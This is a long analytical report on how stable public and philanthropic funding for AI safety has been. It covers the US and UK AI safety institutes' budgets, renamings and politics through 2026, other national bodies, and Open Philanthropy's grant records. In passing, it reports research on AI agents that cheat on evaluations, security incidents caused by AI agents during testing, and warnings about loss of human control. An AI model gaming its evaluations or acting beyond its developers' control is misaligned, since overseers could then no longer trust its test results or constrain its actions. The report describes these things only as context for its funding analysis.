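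How much AI safety work this removed depends on what counts as safety work. The institute kept testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which is safety work whatever it is called. Its mission statement doesn't mention models that act against their own developers' intentions, though work on that problem is a large part of what philanthropists fund in this field. Some of that work continued anyway. According to NIST's page for the institute, one of its research posts deals with AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The change narrowed the institute's safety work and added duties that a safety researcher might not want to work on, but the institute's funding did not change.

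### Directors, reports and the White House in 2026

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. Arvind Raman, a Purdue University engineer whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST in May, has since also served as the institute's acting director.

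At about the same time, control of the institute began to shift towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, dates the first step to around April, when Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the institute jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

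The institute stopped publishing assessments over the summer. The most recent one on its page is of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. In August members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. The halt is hard to reconcile with the administration's budget request for 2027, sent to Congress in April, which included $5 million for the institute to carry out "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

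The halt does not prove that the institute is testing less. Reuters describes it as part of the administration's framework for testing the most advanced models before companies release them, and an office can test models for the government without publishing the results. But outside researchers, foreign governments and customers of AI companies could use only the published results, so for them the halt has the same effect as an end to testing.

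By mid-October 2026 the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. This renaming changed much less than the one in 2025, which altered what the staff were supposed to do. The duties on the institute's page are essentially those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The number of renamings is therefore a poor measure of instability.

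More importantly, the institute's officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope had been for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in this area. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but with no reports appearing, nobody outside government could spot one.

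The institute is probably small enough that losing a handful of staff would damage it. The 2027 request would add about $16 million and 34 posts, or roughly $470,000 a post including equipment, computing and overheads. At that rate, the present $11.0 million would support about 23 people. This estimate is rough because the new posts may cost more or less than the existing ones. If it is close, the three officials bound for the White House are more than a tenth of the staff.

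### Is the budget volatile?

The institute's budget has been steady, although people often cite it as the main example of volatile government funding for AI safety. If the three years are taken as 10, 10 and 11, the budget never fell and its coefficient of variation is about 0.05, compared with 0.71 for Coefficient Giving's fast-growing AI safety commitments.

Three years is a very short record, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 are limits on spending. If NIST spent well below them in a year when staff were leaving, actual spending would have varied more than these figures do. The test was also easy in some respects, because eliminating an $11 million programme saves almost nothing in an agency of NIST's size, and a president looking for savings would start elsewhere. The $100 million budget that supporters now propose would be more tempting to cut.

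Nearly everything the money pays for has been volatile. Someone who took a job at the institute in 2024 to work on AI safety could have kept the same salary from the same account until the end of 2026. In that time they would have seen at least three directors leave, had their duties rewritten by a new administration and lost the ability to publish. The institute's appropriation specified an office and a maximum sum but left the purpose of the work largely to the Commerce Secretary, so the purpose changed when a new Secretary took office. A private grant would usually specify its purpose and might name the researcher in charge.

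According to the Associated Press article, some observers think the move towards the White House will help the budget, because officials who work near the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. The president's 2027 budget request gives this view some support. It would increase the institute's funding by about $17 million while cutting funding for the rest of NIST's laboratories by about 16%. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology research $19 million. The House Science Committee's briefing links the institute's increase to the AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy. Kratsios's office led the work on that plan.

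The timing weakens the argument, because the administration sent its request to Congress in April, about when Lutnick was inviting the White House officials in and six months before the plan to move staff. So the larger request reflects an interest in AI testing that was already there, and nobody can yet say whether the closer relationship will add to it. The White House offices also have little money to share. Kratsios's office has a budget of just under $8 million, less than the institute's, and the request would keep it the same.

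More money from this source might also be less secure. An increase that came from being close to one president would depend on that president's continued interest, and the next president could see the institute as a predecessor's project. Support from both parties contributed a good deal to the institute's survival in 2025. If its findings came to look like the White House's own, the opposition would find it harder to defend the institute.

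### Why Congress rejected the cuts for 2026

The administration had tried to cut NIST sharply a year earlier. Its fiscal 2026 request would have cut the whole commerce, justice and science bill by 18.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, written by the committee's Democrats, puts the proposed cut to NIST's research at $150 million and calls the proposals "draconian". Federal Budget IQ's figures imply a smaller cut of about $100 million.

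The Senate committee had already ignored the White House's request for cuts by July 2025. Friedman (2025) reported in *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill to support NIST cyber, AI* that the committee approved $1.6 billion for NIST by 19 votes to 10. The final act provided $1.847 billion. It passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15 in January 2026. The White House issued a statement supporting the bill, even though Congress had rejected the cuts.

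Legislators gave different reasons for voting for the act. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, cited technology exports, regional innovation and jobs across the country. Her House counterpart, Tom Cole, also a Republican, stressed competition with China. Democrats presented the act as a defence of science against the president. None of these reasons depended on a view about AI safety, so members of both parties could support NIST without agreeing about it.

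Local interests probably mattered at least as much. The act contained more than $1.7 billion for projects chosen by individual members, over $660 million of it in NIST's accounts. The previous year's long continuing resolution had eliminated such projects, and another would have done the same, so members who wanted their projects had a strong reason to finish a regular bill. Members also protected the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million scheme that helps small manufacturers through centres around the country, and barred the administration from reducing the number of active centres.

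Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to NIST's laboratories, which have fewer local constituents, but still reduced their funding by almost 2%. It gave the institute the same limit as in 2024.

To restrain the executive, the act also required agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and to get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting any programme listed in the accompanying statement or moving its money elsewhere. These rules respond to the methods used in 2025 and would have made that year's dismissals slower and more visible, but they give the institute limited protection. Because "up to $10 million" is a maximum, NIST could arguably spend less without "cutting" anything. The layoff rule also doesn't keep any particular director in the job, as the events of April showed.

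### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

The coalition that saved NIST's 2026 budget has been weaker for 2027. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee took up a bill that would give NIST about $1 billion excluding earmarks, about $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026). Most of the cut would fall on NIST's laboratories, which would lose $119 million, or 14%, according to the committee's Democrats.

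The same bill would put $274.6 million of earmarks into NIST's research account, more than twice its cut to the laboratories, and keep the manufacturing scheme's funding intact. The House committee evidently has money for NIST but prefers to spend it on projects whose results members can show their constituents.

A cut of that size could affect the institute even if its own budget line grew, because the institute shares an account with other parts of NIST and works with them to write guidelines and develop standards. If the institute had $28 million but the rest of the agency shrank, it would have to hire from outside for expertise that it can now borrow from other parts of NIST.

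Senate appropriators released draft bills on November 12 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*), six months after the House. The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion and mentions AI among the fields in which the country should stay ahead, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary has no figure for the institute and does not specify whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks. If the total excludes earmarks, the Senate is offering about $75 million more than the House, but still less than NIST has now.

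Neither bill had become law when fiscal 2027 began on October 1. Congress had already passed a continuing resolution that keeps the institute at roughly its 2026 funding rate until December 11. The House approved the resolution by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

By December 8 Congress had not agreed on how to fund the government after the 11th, and the disputes holding up the institute's budget had nothing to do with AI. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a Senate plan to fund the government into early 2027 as part of a large package that included the annual defence bill, a farm bill and possibly health care reforms. The talks also depended on money for military action against Iran. House leaders responded with a narrower short-term bill,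 as CBS News (2026) reported in *House unveils short-term funding bill to avoid shutdown*. If both plans failed, agencies would run out of money for the third time in 2026.

Another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, said he had heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills and expected an extension to February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration reportedly suggested March 31, which would keep the institute at its old budget for half the fiscal year. If Congress then approved the extra money, NIST could still spend it after the fiscal year ended, because its research funds do not expire, but the 34 new employees would start much later than planned.

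Stopgaps can include exceptions for particular programmes, known as anomalies. The White House sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wanted, which Trapnell says includes missile defence, other defence spending, wildfire control and unspecified "other priorities". An exception for the institute would be the first firm evidence that its closeness to the White House brings it money.

The elections of November 3 mainly changed who will finish this work. Republicans lead both chambers of the outgoing Congress, which stays in office until January. Kalra (2026), in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, reported in September that any broader budget deal would probably depend on the election result. After the elections, the House Freedom Caucus, a group of Republicans on the party's right, urged colleagues not to use "our remaining power" on the Senate's package. They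 plainly expected to have less power in the new year. They wanted an extension at current spending levels, which would freeze the institute's funding too. If the extension lasts into February or March, the new Congress will decide whether the institute gets $11 million, $28 million or something in between.

### Bills to put the institute into law

No statute defines the institute, which made the changes to its name and mission since 2025 possible. Legislators in both parties want to establish it in law. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

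The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Obernolte called this insufficient for the duties the bill assigns and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want an argument over it to endanger the bill. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and backing.

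Even $100 million a year would only have been an authorization, which Congress does not have to fund. Appropriations can fall far short of authorizations, as they have for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. A 2022 law authorized $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, less than half of that, and the president has asked for $4.0 billion. If Congress treated a $100 million authorization the same way, the institute could easily receive only $40 million or $20 million.

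The $20 million figure could become an obstacle, since it is lower than the $27 million or $28 million the administration has requested for 2027. Authorized sums serve as a procedural ceiling, so an opponent of a larger budget could cite the figure as the amount Congress thought appropriate. It made more sense when compared with the $10 million of 2026, which it would double.

The bill would help the institute mainly by writing its duties into law. A future Commerce Secretary could not drop them by issuing a new mission statement, and a president who wanted to close the institute would need Congress to agree. These protections address the kinds of instability the institute has experienced. An administration could still dismiss a director or choose which duties to take seriously, and the committee's cap on experts might limit the staff more tightly than the budget does.

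Obernolte is also working on a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combines legal status for the institute with safety rules for the most advanced models and a national computing resource for researchers. It would also override many state laws on AI, which makes it much harder to pass than the bill the committee approved unanimously. Including the institute in the broader bill might give it a permanent place in a major law or leave it without any statute for years.

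### The National Science Foundation's grants

NSF supports AI safety research at universities, which receive little of the institute's own money. In 2023 it launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy as a partner, and it announced $10.9 million in the first round of awards, about as much as the institute receives in a year. The risk to these grants differs from the risk to the institute's budget, because researchers must win a new grant every few years from a pool that Congress may shrink. The president proposed to cut NSF by 57% for 2026, which Congress refused, and by 54.7% for 2027. NSF estimates that the latest cut would reduce the share of competitive proposals it funds from 18% to 7%. Money for AI research would fall too, although AI is one of the administration's priorities. The House committee proposed cutting NSF's budget by 20%, to $7 billion, while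 the Senate draft would raise it slightly, to $8.8 billion. In April 2026 Trump also dismissed all 22 sitting members of the board that governs NSF and approves its major awards, and the seats were still empty in early July. A university group planning its next three years of AI safety work must therefore allow for the possibility that its chances of winning a grant will fall by more than half.

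## The UK institute and other national bodies through elections and spending reviews

Britain and the United States announced their institutes within days of each other in autumn 2023. The UK institute has since worked under three prime ministers and two governing parties, it has changed its name once, and its parent department has been reorganised. Its budget has been several times larger than the US institute's, and since June 2025 ministers have planned it years ahead. This makes it the best available test of whether public funding is steadier when it is planned over a longer period.

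### What the official figures count

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* called this "initial start-up funding", and it was meant to cover a wider job than the institute has. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over only the safety research and testing. Finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities stayed elsewhere in the department. People sometimes mistake the £100 million for the institute's first annual budget, which makes everything since look like a steep cut.

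| Announced | Sum | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | start-up phase | commitment to the taskforce |
| April 2025 | £66 million | 2025/26 | annual budget |
| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | multi-year total |
| October 2025 | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | annual budgets (the same £240 million, divided) |
| October 2026 | £120 million extra | no dates given | addition to the plan |

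DSIT (2025) published the usually quoted figure of £66 million in April of that year as a planned budget for a single year, rounded to the nearest million. Quoting it beside the £240 million can mislead in either direction, because the larger figure covers four years.

None of these figures shows actual spending, which can be very different. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) found that the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, about eleven times the institute's £66 million budget. The shortfall may have had nothing to do with the institute, but with a gap that large, outsiders have little reason to assume that the institute spent its full budget.

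Under the October 2025 plan, the institute's budgets from 2025/26 to 2029/30 have a coefficient of variation of about 0.04, almost the same as the US institute's 0.05. Their largest fall is 9%.

### The change of government in July 2024

Labour won the general election of July 4, 2024, after fourteen years of Conservative-led government. The institute was then about eight months old, and no statute protected it. Sunak had promised to invest in the safe development of AI "for the rest of the decade", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, but a prime minister cannot commit the next government to spending.

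Labour kept the institute and continued work the Conservatives had started. In May 2024 the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). Labour opened the scheme to applicants that autumn. The total was still £8.5 million, though only £4 million was available in the first phase, for around 20 projects (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also stayed in post.

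The effect on the institute's own budget is harder to judge, because the £100 million start-up fund gives no annual baseline. However, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in DSIT evidence to a parliamentary committee in November 2024 that the previous week's Budget had raised the department's research funding by 8.5% in real terms. The following April, the department described the institute's £66 million as "continued investment".

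Labour also said it wanted to legislate on the most powerful AI systems, which might have given the institute a legal footing. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, repeated that ambition in March 2025 when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But in July, when asked about statutory powers, she answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). The election did not disrupt the institute's work, but the institute still depended on ministers wanting to keep it.

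### The supercomputers that Labour shelved

Labour did not keep all of the Conservatives' AI policy. In August 2024, a month after taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of public computing projects that the Conservatives had launched in the same months as the taskforce. About £800 million was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. New Electronics' *UK government announces £100m investment in AI foundation models* reported that the taskforce's £100 million came on top of around £900 million for the two projects, and the government later promised more.

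The department said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion without budgeting for it. An incoming government has an interest in blaming its predecessor, but the explanation fits what happened next. Labour brought both projects back at the June 2025 spending review, with up to £750 million for Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a plan to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, told MPs that the government had earmarked £250 million for computing that British researchers and startups could use for free (Kendall (2025)). By January 2026 the government was counting £2 billion of commitments to expand computing capacity, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. These commitments suggest that the government had supported public computing all along and had objected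 to the lack of funding.

Isambard-AI is evidence against the idea that the institute survived because Labour cared more about safety than about computing. This supercomputer in Bristol, which the Conservatives announced in September 2023, went ahead without interruption and opened in July 2025. It was part of the same policy as the shelved computing projects and served the same researchers, but unlike them it was already under construction, with money allocated and suppliers at work.

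Contracts protect much of the department's spending in this way. The National Audit Office counted £21.7 billion of long-term commitments that the department could not cancel, equal to 34% of its allocation from 2025/26 to 2028/29. Ministers could have closed the institute, but it already had staff, a chair and agreements with AI companies, and closing it would have saved little. Its £66 million budget is about 5% of what Labour saved, on paper, by shelving the computing projects. The institute also worked in one of the few areas where Britain could claim to lead other countries.

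This record is encouraging for small programmes that are already running, but discouraging for large ones that a government has only announced. A temporary cut can also do more harm to an institute than to a supercomputer. Edinburgh lost about ten months and at least £50 million of the planned funding, but it can still get its supercomputer. An institute that lost its funding for ten months would lose most of its researchers to AI companies, and a later government could not bring them back by announcing new money.

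### The new name in February 2025

On February 14, 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images, and said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

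Ten days later Kyle put it more strongly in a statement to Parliament, saying that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The institute's founding document does not bear this out. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons
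- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems
- loss of control, meaning that people could no longer constrain what a system does

The document also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, and Donelan gave the same example in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Freedom of speech was not among the 2023 testing priorities, so when Kyle ruled it out, he was excluding work the institute had never planned to do.

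Kyle's defence was that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations use AI safely and responsibly. At best, this partly replaces the 2023 plan, which was for a government body with access to the most advanced models to test them for discrimination. The competition instead supports people developing remedies for discrimination.

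It is less clear how much actual work stopped. The 2023 document described what early tests would "likely" cover, and a plan to study discrimination does not show that many people were doing so. Hogarth, who had led the taskforce before the institute existed, supported Kyle's account, saying the focus had been on security from the start. Donelan's letter also partly supports that account, because the letter placed "both AI safety and security" within the institute's scope.

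Technical AI safety work fared much better than the institute's new name suggested. The February press release named weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but not loss of control. But Kyle said in a statement to Parliament that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In March the institute opened a £5 million fund, with grants of up to £200,000 each, for research including how people can monitor autonomous AI systems and intervene. Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in the field in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The Alignment Project followed later that year.

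The March fund may not have been entirely new money. The grants scheme Donelan announced still had £4.5 million set aside for later phases, close to the size of the new fund, and the government did not explain how the two were related.

Kyle's assurance was therefore accurate for someone at the institute working on dangerous capabilities or alignment, but wrong for someone who had hoped to test models for discrimination. The government announced no job losses and added a team. The change was modest compared with the American renaming, which also gave the US institute the task of resisting foreign regulation. Still, it shows that a budget does little to guarantee an institute's purpose, since a minister removed part of the published remit with a press release and a written statement, without needing a vote in Parliament.

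### The 2025 spending review

In the June 2025 spending review, the institute had to compete with all other public spending for the first time. It received £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme meant mainly to spread the use of AI and expand the British AI industry. Ministers linked safety to economic growth by arguing that people and businesses would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

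The institute's £240 million over four years works out at £60 million a year, a cut of 9% from £66 million before inflation. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations" in a footnote to its October 2025 plan. Most of the bodies listed beside the institute did better. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period, and the department promised to look for chances to give it more. The National Academies and the National Measurement System also got increases.

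The institute would get less money each year but could plan further ahead. Its published budget had previously covered one year at a time, and now it had figures up to March 2030. Labour had thus budgeted for Sunak's unfunded promise to invest for the rest of the decade. For a manager hiring researchers, four years at £60 million may well be worth more than one year at £66 million with nothing promised afterwards.

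A flat budget does not suit the institute, because its work is growing. Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor as AI minister, told Parliament in September 2026 that, in the institute's own tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Longer tasks generally take more computing and staff time to test. Even so, the institute kept growing. DSIT (2026) reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. The cut evidently did not cause staff losses like those the US institute suffered in a year when its own budget was unchanged.

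### A new prime minister, a new department and £120 million

The minister responsible for the institute has changed again since the spending review, with Kendall replacing Kyle, and in December 2025 the department rewrote its priorities. The old list had nothing specifically about safety, but the new one includes "technology you can trust", and the department reports the institute's work under that heading. The only indicator for this priority is the share of adults who come across potentially harmful content online. The institute could do excellent work for years without changing that figure, which could count against it because the department reserves the right to cut programmes that fail to deliver.

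By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, again without a change of party. The government seems to have merged the science department into a larger one soon afterwards. It published Narayan's October 12 speech on AI security under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). At the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the old department. A merger need not affect the institute's money, but it means new ministers and officials take over a four-year plan they didn't write.

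So far the changes have brought the institute more money. On October 24 the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million" for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury listed another item in the same package as £10 million "per year", so the £120 million is presumably a total for several years. If it is all new money, it raises the £240 million plan by half. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would increase the institute's funding from £60 million to £100 million a year. The coefficient of variation would then rise to about 0.21, entirely because of growth.

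Headlines about the Budget made the institute's funding look larger than it was. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, of which the institute's share is about a sixth. Much of the rest goes to chip design, cyber defence and investment in AI companies. A further £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million worth of access to their models. The lab's work is similar to the institute's own testing for biological risks, so the two may compete for the same specialists.

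The increase came when money was short. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) estimated that higher borrowing costs since the spring would add an average of £14 billion a year to the government's debt interest. Events over the summer help to explain why ministers made an exception. AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the new money as a response to growing concern about such risks. The institute had also reported an incident of its own, according to Narayan, but this did not count against it in the Chancellor's funding decisions. Its budget could shrink if concern fades, although there is no sign of that yet.

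The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would be the institute's new vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On November 29 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about AI companies that use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

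The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. The warning concerns loss of control, which the 2025 press release announcing the institute's new name did not mention. The prime minister used the institute's findings to argue for an international agreement, which gave them more publicity than the institute could have given them alone. The US institute also moved closer to the centre of government in 2026, but it stopped publishing its assessments.

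### Canada, Singapore and the European Union

In its April 2024 budget, Justin Trudeau's government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI safety institute, which opened that November. This averages C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the UK institute's budget. Trudeau left office in March 2025, but the institute continued under Mark Carney, and in July 2025 it was among the first partners in the UK institute's Alignment Project. Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party, however, so the programme has not yet faced a change of governing party. The five-year total also doesn't show how much the institute has spent in any one year.

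Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government put S$50 million into the centre in 2022 to develop technology for sharing data securely and checking that AI systems are trustworthy. It made the centre the country's AI safety institute in May 2024, the same month that Lawrence Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong as prime minister. The multi-year budget outlasted the change of leader and came to cover more safety work, though the governing party again stayed the same.

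The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of these bodies. It is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act of 2024 makes it responsible for supervising the companies that build general-purpose AI models. Closing it or removing those duties would require new EU legislation. It has more than 125 staff, although many of them work on innovation and industrial policy rather than safety. The Commission funds it from its own staff budget and the Digital Europe Programme, a seven-year fund that ends in 2027, so there is no single yearly figure to compare with the UK institute's £60 million. The office kept operating after the European elections of June 2024, but the transition was easy because Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission.

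In Britain, Canada and Singapore, multi-year money has outlasted a change of leader, but not yet a change of governing party. The UK institute survived a change of governing party in July 2024, but it had no published multi-year settlement at the time. It survived because it cost little, already had staff and had the support of both parties. Its four-year plan has been through only the handover from Starmer to Burnham. The next spending review could revise the later years of that plan, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, seven months before the plan ends.

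## Grant records of the philanthropic funders that remained after FTX

The large philanthropic funders of AI safety publish nothing as definite as the UK institute's plan, which gives a sum for every year to March 2030. Anyone judging how steady their funding has been must piece the record together from grant databases, annual letters and outsiders' counts.

Open Philanthropy, which began funding work on AI risks in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has the longest and most important record. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It now gives far more to AI safety than it did a decade ago, but its funding for technical research slumped between 2022 and 2025.

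### The largest funder, year by year

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis written as a work trial at Epoch, is the best source for the early years. It collected the 107 grants that Open Philanthropy had filed under AI risk, adjusted them for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year but accounts for only 42% of the variation. The published statistics imply that the yearly totals were typically about $26 million above or below the line, almost three times the yearly rise. With only seven totals and this much scatter, even the upward trend could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

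Much of this scatter comes from the way funders date their grants. The Good Ventures database records the full amount of each grant in the month it was awarded, even if the money is meant to last several years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Year by year, that grant alone appears in the record as $11 million followed by four years of zero. Its coefficient of variation is 2.0 and its largest fall is 100%, although the centre could have spent $2.2 million every year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's totals to large multi-year grants.

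For recent years there are several totals, which count different things. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Year | Technical research only | Wider AI safety work | Where the wider figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 46 | outside count of the public database |
| 2024 | 46 to 50 | 168 | the funder |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 | the funder |
| 2026 | – | over 1,000 | the funder's September forecast |

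The funder's wider figures cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Much of the apparent increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 probably reflects a change of definition. The technical column is more reliable for year-to-year comparison because the funder compared those two years itself.

Funding for technical research had been falling before 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) used the database to show that these grants peaked in 2022. Excluding grants for evaluations, which test what AI models can do, they had dropped by about 80%. Open Philanthropy's own review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, is consistent with this. It put technical grants at roughly $50 million, about half of which went to better benchmarks for AI agents. A laboratory that built tests could therefore have been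 well funded while one that studied how to make models safer struggled to find money.

The recovery was just as abrupt. Technical grants more than tripled in 2025. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year because it might put longer-term growth first. Five months later, it committed $352 million in one month, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the funder could not predict its own spending six months ahead, its grantees probably could not either.

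The 2026 total also includes a lot of money for later years. The grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI described earlier total about $138 million but pay for roughly $58 million of work a year over their terms. A drop in new commitments in 2027 would not by itself mean that either group was short of money. Grantees will face more difficulty when many of the 2026 grants expire within about a year of each other.

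### What the databases leave out

A fall in the most recent year of a grant database is weak evidence that the funder gave less, because some grants may not be listed yet. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that the funder usually publishes a grant within a few months of making it, but sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. The funder also withholds a few grants, for instance where publicity would make work in a sensitive political or legal setting less effective. Its database has generally excluded money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures.

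The funder's grant records can fall far short of what it says it has committed. On November 1, 2026, the two funds that hold most of its AI grants listed about $287 million for the year so far, according to Manifund, which is less than the funder says it committed in August.

*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) first reported a "steady downward trend" since 2022 in grants from funders associated with effective altruism. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The author added other sources, found that they contradicted the reported decline, and withdrew some of the conclusions.

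Totals for older years can change too. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, took about a year to correct the 2022 total for its global health fund from $4.8 million to $11 million. The same correction raised the 2023 total from zero to $3.4 million, as a reader noted in a discussion of *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*. The earlier figures would have given a largest fall of 100%.

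Funders also choose their own categories. Open Philanthropy gave £845,790 to ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for technical jobs in AI alignment, and filed the grant under catastrophic-risk "capacity building" rather than AI. According to the analysis of its first 107 AI grants, the downloadable version of the database labelled only three as AI grants, while the website labelled them all. Two careful counts of the same funder's AI safety giving could differ by tens of millions of dollars.

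Private giving is the largest gap in these records. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund started in 2023 by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, has made more than 150 grants. Manifund puts the fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but can itemise only 9% of that, while the fund says it has raised just over $30 million. Gifts that go directly from a wealthy person to a laboratory may leave no public record.

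These gaps most affect measurements of volatility. Late entries make funding appear to fall, bulk entries for multi-year grants make it appear to peak, and most of the funders are too new for these errors to average out. A change of 10% or 20% in a database total is therefore not safe to believe, but the large movements, such as the threefold rise in technical grants, are, because the funder confirms them.

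### The smaller funders

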